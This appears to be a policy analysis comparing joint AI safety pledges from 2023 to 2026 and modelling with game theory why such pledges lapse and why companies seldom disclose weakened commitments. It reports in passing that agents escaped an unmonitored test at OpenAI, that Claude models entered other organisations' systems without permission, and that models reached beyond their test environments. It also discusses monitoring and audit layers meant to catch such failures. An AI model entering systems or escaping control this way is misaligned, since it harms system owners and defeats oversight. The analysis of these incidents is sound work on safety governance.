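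## Joint pledges from 2023 to 2026 compared

Joint pledges do not seem to be revised, unlike a developer's own framework, whose versions anyone can compare. A new pledge appears every year or two, often from some of the same companies, while the old one stays on a government website. The table compares the four main pledges, none of which has a penalty for companies that break it.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadlines | Reporting |
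|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect their weights, share information about risks, mark AI-made audio and images | None | Public reports on models |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; do not build or release a model whose severe risks the company cannot reduce enough | Frameworks due by the February 2025 summit in France | The framework, and reasons for changing it |
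| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None at first; dates in December 2026 and January 2027 came later | To a committee of the company's own board |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories | Ten general principles | None | None |

Five of the Accord's six signatories had also signed the White House commitments in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the first group, and Nvidia joined that September. Only Elon Musk's xAI was new. This overlap makes it fair to treat the Accord as a successor to the 2023 commitments, even though a different president arranged it. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord.

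### The 2023 commitments after the signing

The White House wrote in 2023 that the companies were making their commitments "immediately", so no one was due to check them at a later date. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted the focus on frontier models, which the full text of the commitments defines as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The commitments were therefore mainly promises about models that did not exist yet.

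When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, had already written in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

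Congress had passed no such regulation when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only a handful of the 16 companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to their pledges. The others seem to have neither renewed nor withdrawn theirs. A pledge that lapses this way has no clear end date, which makes it easy to ignore when companies make the next one.

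### Seoul and the February 2025 deadline

In Seoul the companies went further than they had at the White House. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy models if they could not mitigate the risks. This is the only pause commitment in the four texts. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it largely decides when the promise applies. Even so, the promise did not depend on what rivals were doing, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February 2026 policy, in which the company says it cannot commit to the strongest safeguards unilaterally.

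The promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit was much easier to check than anything in the 2023 text, because an outsider only had to see whether the document was out by then.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, so the promise required nothing new of them. Meta published its framework in February 2025, the month it was due. xAI did not publish the final version of its framework until August 2025, about six months late, and Mistral AI had published none by the summer of 2026.

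Overall compliance was unimpressive. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added more signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the summit, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at 20. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Even if all twelve were signatories, at most 60 percent of signatories had complied by then, and the rate must have been lower at the deadline because xAI was late. METR's count may be slightly strict, since a signatory might argue that another of its own documents should count.

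No government seems to have penalised the late companies or even named them. The update log on the official Seoul page has two entries, one for the original publication and one for the added signatories, and neither records who published a framework.

Mistral's framework was 16 months overdue by June 2026, but the delay had not visibly damaged the company's standing with France, which had hosted the summit where the framework was due. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Mistral among the companies whose executives France invited to that month's G7 summit in Évian, where they had a working lunch with the leaders.

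The Seoul commitments followed the Bletchley Park agreement on testing before release. Three of the four developers had reportedly not yet carried out that testing. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called them a historic first. Neither remark explains why the testing had not happened.

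### The four layers of the 2026 Accord

The document that Trump and the six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026 has the title *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It runs to about a page, plus signatures, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or summarises most of it. Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits:

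1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. Its staff make sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
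3. An outside auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

At the time of its accident in July 2026, OpenAI had suitable controls but was not using them where the agents escaped. Under the Accord, the checking team would be responsible for finding such a gap, for example by comparing a list of all running tests with a list of the monitored ones. If the team missed the gap, the auditor could still find it. The board committee would then see both reports and could ask why nobody had closed the gap.

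Similarly, Anthropic failed to run its bioweapons classifiers on contractors' conversations. Requiring other people to check whether the safeguards are switched on is therefore a sensible response to what went wrong in 2026.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had described tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

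On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A checking team at such a company needs the authority to stop a test. The signatories agreed to "empower" such a team, but did not specify what it could do if an executive disagreed. They also left each company to find its own auditor.

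### The argument over "morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". Joe Biden had similarly said in 2023 that the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to ensure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Both presidents spoke of duty because they had no penalty to announce.

According to Duball, Trump also justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying their models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them. This is partly true, since outside reviewers such as METR have needed a company's cooperation to see the important evidence. But the Accord relies on outside auditors, so its signatories evidently think outsiders can do useful work.

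Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks. A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI (Newsroom America, 2026). Even the Accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports.

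A moral obligation can have some force. Company leaders signed the Accord personally, in front of cameras, so a breach would embarrass them more than breaking a pledge on an unsigned web page. But they would be embarrassed only if somebody found out about the breach, and the Accord gives the public very little information for detecting one.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. This 2026 position is weaker than that of 2023, when the companies expected law to come next and said their commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on.

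### What the Accord keeps, adds and drops

The Accord has less in common with the 2023 text than the overlap in signatories suggests. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarises the earlier testing promises as internal and external security tests, carried out partly by independent experts. In 2023 the companies also promised to share information about risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia. The Accord keeps outside scrutiny but reduces information sharing to regular meetings at which the companies will work out standards and best practices.

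The most useful thing the Accord adds is probably that in 2026 the companies promised to let outsiders examine the companies' own controls. In 2023 they had promised to let outsiders attack their models. A model can do well against outside testers even if the company has left its monitoring off in half its research clusters, and only an auditor of the controls would be likely to notice. The Accord also covers both training and release, and it makes named directors responsible for following up.

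A good deal has disappeared. Nothing in the reported text corresponds to the 2023 promises to:

- publish reports on models
- protect model weights from theft
- mark AI-made audio and images
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- research the risks to society

The five companies that signed both texts have not revoked the older promises, and their own frameworks or state law now cover some of the same issues. But the Accord omits the promise to protect model weights without comment, even though Wang and colleagues found less evidence of compliance with that promise than with any other. The Accord's mention of cybersecurity does not replace it, because that concerns what the models might do to other people's systems.

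The loss of public reporting matters more. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any audits. If an auditor finds a company's controls do not work and the company does nothing, outsiders may never learn of it.

The Accord also contains no promise to slow or stop development, even though, according to webindia123, the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control of it. The companies agreed to audits instead. All six had already accepted the Seoul promise not to build models that they could not make safe enough.

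### The first deadlines

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following it up. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

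- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Reporters disagreed about whether these dates were binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, said they were, but added that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, which broke the story, called the underlying accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary. "Nonbinding" is the better description because there is no known consequence for missing a date.

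The timetable has a bigger weakness, which Stan points out. It sets no date for the auditors' actual work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, hold its committee meeting in January and meet every deadline without an audit taking place. The companies have also not fully defined which critical areas the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Until they do, an auditor will have trouble deciding what counts as a failure.

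Even so, this is better than what happened after 2023. The White House commitments never had dates, but the Accord had them within about nine weeks, and a task force led by the director of national intelligence has the job of asking about them. The task force may well get replies, since companies answered a senator's questions about their election pledges more readily than a policy institute's. It is unclear whether it will publish them.

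### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent joint text is also the vaguest. After the September meeting at Dumfries House, the Ditchley Foundation developed the ten principles in confidential discussions with the participants. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists all ten. Some are about control: prudence at the frontier is common sense, power should not be unaccountable, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". Others are that AI should be safe and honest by design, that its benefits should be shared fairly, and that it should serve the environment and create fulfilling work. One simply describes AI as an essential engine of human progress.

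It is unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the text has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation mentions participants from these companies and Amazon among those who "contributed to the development" of the principles. Contributing does not commit a company to following them, and a company that has not signed cannot be in breach.

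The wording of the principles would make a breach hard to identify. For example, it would not settle a dispute over whether a developer's decision to start its largest training run was prudent or reckless. The Seoul text at least committed each company to setting thresholds and explaining them.

The foundation presented the principles as values and limits against which people might judge their choices. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but added that engineers still had to put them into practice, by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system. The New Statesman (Ghana) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, thinks companies cannot go on as if they get to decide what happens, and that governments should listen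 to the developers' own warnings.

The principles may matter more as preparation for an agreement between governments. They refer to "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), and several rival companies helped to write them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI that leaders can ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. That agreement could be easier to negotiate because companies have already accepted the principles in general terms, and governments could cite the principles if the negotiations fail.

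### What the new pledges say about the old ones

One joint announcement did name its predecessor plainly. In September 2023, the White House said its second round of commitments built on those from July. But the eight new companies were making the same promises only two months later, so there was no failure to explain.

The table applies the four questions to each of the later texts, counting the Accord's December timetable as part of the Accord.

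| Successor | Names the pledge and the change? | Says what prevented fulfilment? | Alters something relevant? | Says how a new failure would come to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In general terms | No | Little | Yes, for the frameworks |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

Total Telecom describes the Seoul outcomes as building on the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments. This links Seoul to the earlier summit, but not to the testing agreement that three developers had reportedly failed to carry out. On the fourth question, Seoul does better than either of the 2026 texts because its signatories promised to publish a document by a set date, so METR and others could count which of them had done so.

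The signatories do not mention the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or how well anyone kept them, either in the passages of the Accord that news organisations have published or in their reported remarks at the launch. The closest thing to a judgement of that record was Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which came after a summer in which their models had repeatedly broken into other people's systems. That praise is hard to reconcile with the companies' need for four new layers of self-policing.

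The Accord can reasonably be defended here because its design responds to the failures of 2026, whether or not anyone said so, and a good remedy is worth more than an admission of failure. It therefore gets partial credit on the third question. But the remedy covers only cases where safeguards exist and do not work. It does not address a company that plans good safeguards but releases a model before they are ready because a competitor is about to do the same. A signatory asked to explain what happened to the Seoul promise would have had to mention this second kind of failure.

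In the Dumfries launch statement, the Ditchley Foundation mentions the Bletchley summit only to say that it had organised a preliminary discussion for the summit. It does not mention what the companies agreed there.

Governments also leave their own schemes out of new texts. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, companies can report publicly on how they manage AI risks. Tanner and colleagues note that the reporting framework was updated in May 2026, but that the texts G7 leaders adopted a month later did not mention it.

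The claim that new promises rarely explain old failures holds up well for joint pledges. Neither the three successor pledges nor their launch statements explain why earlier ones failed. The best evidence against the claim still comes from statements by individual companies, above all Anthropic.

### A shared limit on capability

Two months after Greg Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI, he and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, a subject the Accord had left out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would change over time and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before going past one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

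This is an if-then commitment to pause, much like those in the early company frameworks, but with the same threshold for everyone. It would also need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

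$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and no developer could train a model below it until its safeguards had passed.

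Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly because tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a developer can compute easily during training, without laboratory trials with novices or a panel to interpret the results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at finding software flaws, for example, without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A developer could therefore stay within the limit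 and still build the dangerous system it was supposed to prevent.

The most obvious alternative is a limit on the computing power used in training, but Kaplan's figures are evidence against that too. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, typically fewer than outsiders had estimated. A fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models as algorithms improved.

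Neither Altman and Brockman nor Kaplan seems to have said why the earlier pause pledges failed. OpenAI came closest when it said in late November that its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would directly address this cause, since a company loses less by stopping if its rivals must stop at the same point. But OpenAI was describing pauses it had carried out, and it did not connect the remark to the promises that it, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had loosened, or to the one all four had made in Seoul.

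Kaplan's objections are also useful because they show how this pledge could fail, and the developers still have time to choose another measure. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some common limit is worth discussing, whereas the companies at the White House in September did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet agreed on what to measure, who would check the result or what would happen if a competitor refused to join.

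## Why pledges lapse and why successors seldom say so

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentioned what other developers might do when they loosened their safety promises. A small model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why rivals matter so much and which kinds of promise developers could keep despite having them.

### Two developers and a promise to wait

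Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful new model without adequate safeguards. Each can wait until the safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The table gives invented values for the four outcomes, with A's value first. These values cover everything a developer cares about, including safety and money.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

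If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by proceeding. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both proceed and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If both developers promise to wait but lose nothing by breaking the promise, the numbers in the table stay the same and both still proceed. A developer with a conscience might keep its word, but then it would lose something by breaking it, and the table should include that loss.

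With a penalty of 2 for proceeding, A would do better by waiting whatever B did. If B waited, A would get 2 from proceeding instead of 4, less than the 3 it gets from waiting. If B proceeded, A would get −1 from proceeding instead of 1, less than the 0 it gets from waiting. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because proceeding never gains a developer more than 1. The penalty could be a fine, but lost customers, resignations or embarrassment would also work if they outweighed that gain.

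The penalty has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A waits, B proceeds, and A ends up with 0. A could get 1 by withdrawing its promise and proceeding, if withdrawing didn't lower its payoff. A developer with a strict pause commitment is in roughly this position if its rivals have none. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave Time much the same reason for the February 2026 revision. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he said the company didn't feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

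The same pressure affects ordinary budgets. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a developer's rivals can spend less on safety than it does, so its commitments tend to erode even if it never has to decide whether to pause.

A could instead promise to wait only as long as B does. If B believes this and knows that A will find out what it is doing, B can no longer expect to get 4 by proceeding alone. Its options are now both waiting, worth 3, or both proceeding, worth 1, so it waits. This is a good argument for an escape clause, which otherwise looks like a loophole. But A must keep its promise rather than proceed alone to get 4, and it must know what B is doing. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic was in a poor position to know what its competitors were doing, especially with models they were still training or using only internally.

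### A rival that would rather race

The conditional promise stops working if B would rather have both proceed than have both wait. Suppose B values both proceeding at 3 and both waiting at 1, while proceeding alone is still worth 4 and waiting alone 0. Under A's offer, B gets 1 by waiting and 3 by proceeding, so it proceeds. That releases A from its promise, and both proceed as they would have without it. A penalty on B could still work, but it would have to be above 3.

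When both players have B's preferences, game theorists call the game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind. In each round, two unsafe players got 2 each and two safe players got 1 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

An unsafe player in that experiment also ran a growing risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who always played safe could expect 59 each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Racing was therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster was below about 13 percent (1 − 59/68). This suggests that a real developer's preference for racing may depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and that evidence of danger could change its mind.

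Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI developers because he thought some close rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. But this would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by continuing while the other waits. His conclusion holds only if these companies would refuse a pause even if everyone else joined it. He may well be right about some of them, but he chose not to name them, so outsiders cannot check.

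The companies' conduct doesn't settle the question either, because a developer without a binding agreement proceeds in both games. Only its response to a serious offer of joint restraint would show which game it is in. By September 2026, according to Duball, several of the developers at the White House meeting had called for slower frontier development. OpenAI later made a similar proposal for shared limits. If these companies mean it, they would rather all wait than all proceed, and a conditional promise could work among them. But a company risks little by calling for a collective slowdown while nobody is organising one.

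Some researchers think that even the prisoner's dilemma is too pessimistic a model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, who treat competition between states as a trust dilemma. They argue that a race makes war and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is each side's best outcome. In the original table, this would reduce the value of proceeding alone from 4 to, say, 2. Each side would then wait if it expected the other to wait, and proceed only out of distrust. A promise with no penalty for breaking it could be enough if the other side believed it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

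These arguments are probably weaker for companies than for states. A company that delays a product can lose customers and investors within months, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. It could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if everyone would be safer waiting.

### Causes that do not depend on rivals

Some pledges would have been in trouble even if the developer had no competitors. Four causes stand out:

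- The developer made the promise before it knew the cost. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had based its upper safety levels on what would make the risk low, without working out what the company could achieve. Its leaders later thought they might need those protections within two years. He saw no plausible way to have them ready without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He also noted that the first such policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were about as good as they have ever been. This cause is documented, by someone who helped design the policies.
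- Nobody can measure the trigger. Anthropic has documented this for biological weapons, but the problem is wider. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive frameworks and found that thresholds repeatedly lost their numbers. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI progress, with doubling the rate of 2020 to 2024 as its example. It later replaced this with an unspecified acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.
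- The developer can amend its own promise. Zhu found that when an existing commitment changed, the new version was weaker, absent or in another document 75 percent of the time. If new commitments also count as changes, the share falls to just under half. The power to amend is documented, but it only makes a lapse easy. The motive has to come from somewhere else.
- The officials who asked for the promise have left. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal safety requirements for AI. The change of government is documented, but its effect on how companies treated their 2023 commitments is inferred.

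These causes can also combine with competition. If a developer learns that a safeguard will take three years instead of one, keeping its promise gives rivals three times as long to get ahead.

### What developers leave out of their own accounts

None of this explains why successor pledges so rarely include a reason for the earlier lapse. Zhu's study has the best evidence on how much developers leave out. It covers the public frameworks of twelve developers and traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For eight of the revisions, the developer published some account of the changes, such as a change log or an announcement. The other four were by xAI, which published none.

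Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each significant change. Of the 392 changes in the eight revisions with an account:

- 36 percent were clear from the account.
- 34 percent appeared only in general terms. For example, a developer might write that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, without saying which ones.
- 30 percent did not appear at all.

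These figures measure whether developers disclosed a change, not whether they explained the reason for it. Developers can't explain a change they don't mention, so they explained at most 70 percent of the changes, and probably far fewer.

Even Anthropic, which gave an unusually long explanation for withdrawing its best-known promise, the pause commitment, in version 3.0, said much less about its other changes. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in that revision. Anthropic left 27 of them out of its account and described another 31 only in general terms. It did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

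OpenAI's 2025 rewrite has a similar gap. In its first framework, the company committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second framework kept only a clause allowing outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and this change is not listed in the change log.

Developers were also less open about changes that weakened a commitment. By Zhu's stricter standard, which treats a vague mention as a failure to disclose, they did not properly disclose 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of changes that strengthened a commitment.

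Developers failed to properly disclose about half of their strengthenings, which is surprising because a company has every reason to advertise its improvements. Much of the poor disclosure must therefore come from something other than a wish to hide bad news. If developers had disclosed weakenings as often as strengthenings, about 97 of the 187 weakenings would have lacked proper disclosure. The actual number was 130, so on this rough calculation only the extra 33, about a quarter of the poorly disclosed weakenings, need an explanation specific to weakenings.

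Zhu considers two theories from the study of organisations. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster describes "structural secrecy", in which specialists each know only their own part of the work. A change log written by such people would have many gaps, but they would not favour either kind of change. The other theory is "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. That would make unfavourable changes harder to see. The difference between 70 and 52 percent fits the second theory better, but Zhu doesn't infer intent. The people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they have designed.

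The comparison also depends on judging whether a developer mentioned a change clearly or vaguely, which is difficult. Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions, and the other coders were all AI models. They mostly agreed on whether a developer had mentioned a change at all, but often disagreed on how clear the mention was. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the gap between good and bad news.

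### What an open withdrawal costs

Publicity gives companies a simple reason to be quieter about a weaker promise. Suppose that openly withdrawing a promise costs a company 10 in bad publicity. Dropping it silently costs 20 if outsiders notice, because they can also accuse the company of hiding the change, and nothing if they don't. If they notice 30 percent of the time, silence costs 6 on average:

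$$0.3 \times 20 = 6$$

The company does better by saying nothing, even though discovery would do it twice as much harm as an announcement. Announcing becomes the better choice only if the chance of discovery rises above 50 percent, or if the harm from discovery exceeds about 33. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

The calculation suggests that companies will announce changes to well-known promises and keep quiet about obscure ones. Outsiders were almost certain to notice the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, so silence would have meant a loss of nearly 20 for the company. They were much less likely to notice the disappearance of a list of capabilities that few of them had read about. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 fits this pattern, but it would look the same if the company had honestly concentrated on what mattered most.

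Silence also becomes riskier when a company makes many changes. Suppose it makes five silent edits, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being noticed, and outsiders who notice one will compare the whole text and find the rest. The chance that they find all five is then about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). The company would lose 100 if the edits were discovered, so it would lose about 83 on average by staying silent, compared with 50 by announcing them all. A company that expects someone to compare the complete documents therefore has a good reason to disclose every change.

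The press coverage is consistent with the basic incentive. Even PC Gamer, a computer games publication, ran a story on Anthropic's open withdrawal. The headline called the pause commitment the company's "defining safety promise", and the article began by calling the news unnerving. But it also quoted Anthropic's reasons at some length, so readers got the company's explanation along with the bad news.

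Google DeepMind softened its wording on pauses in February 2025. Axios and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both reported on weakened commitments 17 months later, after the Future of Life Institute had published its index. They named Google DeepMind alongside three other companies, which shared the criticism. WBUR wrote that the companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. Neither report mentioned smaller changes, such as OpenAI's on outside access.

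This comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had made safety central to its reputation, so its withdrawal would probably have attracted more attention than Google DeepMind's even if both had made identical announcements. Still, the climate targets that firms dropped in 2020 support the same conclusion, since the few failures that reached the news were ones the firms had admitted.

Staying silent about a lapsed pledge helped companies much less with expert reviewers. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its "walk-back" on pausing and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding" on the same subject, but Anthropic still received the better overall grade. The publicity incentive for silence is therefore documented in a few cases and depends on an audience that does not read the frameworks. Nobody has shown that a company stayed silent because of it.

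### Legal claims

If a company admits it broke a promise, the admission could help someone sue it. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. False statements about safety can also create liability. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer a sentence about "continuous improvement" to one about a missed obligation.

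But both of Duball's examples concern harm that AI systems have done or might do. Neither shows lawyers removing an admission from a safety pledge, so this cause of silence is inferred. There is also some evidence against giving it too much weight, because Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, while preparing to sell shares, that its bioweapons classifiers had missed contractors' conversations for nearly a year.

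### Pledges that belong to someone else

Governments refer to earlier pledges more readily when the pledges are their own. In September 2023, the White House mentioned its July commitments alongside its other work on AI, such as a May meeting with four chief executives. The published passages of the Accord, which another president arranged, contain no similar reference to earlier pledges. An administration has little to gain from crediting its predecessor's work, and if it called that work a failure, people might ask why its own voluntary agreement would do better.

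The Dumfries House Principles had a new convener, the Ditchley Foundation, which *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes as running discussions on international affairs. The foundation had no earlier AI pledge of its own to account for. The King also held a reception at Buckingham Palace for people who had worked on the text, and a host who wants everyone to attend is unlikely to start by listing the pledges they have broken.

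This explanation fits the conveners but not the companies. Most of the Accord's signatories had also signed in 2023, and any of them could have said at the launch what had gone wrong. Only a few texts document the pattern, and the motive behind it is inferred.

### The missing duty to explain

No one was required to explain what happened to the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a way to monitor them. This lack of accountability is the best-documented cause on the list, but it explains only why companies could stay silent, not why they would want to.

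A duty to explain doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either, because a developer can justify a revision in general terms and still leave out many individual changes. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks. Zhu found that developers had not properly disclosed 60 percent of the significant changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 percent in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference.

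### Whether companies avoid naming competition

Another theory is that companies don't blame competition because doing so would invite remedies they oppose. If everyone admitted that no developer could wait alone without falling behind, the obvious next step would be a rule requiring all developers to wait.

The speeches at the Accord's launch give this theory some support. Basu quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," and Duball reports that Huang also described the developers as "moving together as one". If safety and speed never conflict, competition cannot have caused an earlier safety pledge to lapse. The Future of Life Institute also found that public reassurances from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

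However, several signatories have named competition as a reason and proposed remedies. Anthropic did so in its February revision, and OpenAI did in November when it complained that pausing had put it at a disadvantage. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

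Testing models before release is very different from making everyone pause, so a company could support testing and still oppose a pause. Even so, the simple form of the theory is wrong about at least three of the Accord's signatories.

President Trump's opposition to federal legislation on AI may better explain the government's silence. The Accord was supposed to show that the industry could govern itself, and a paragraph explaining that earlier promises had failed because of competition would have undermined that message. The president's opposition is documented, but the idea that it kept such a paragraph out of the text is an inference, and the public record contains no drafts that could confirm it.

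### When silence may be innocent

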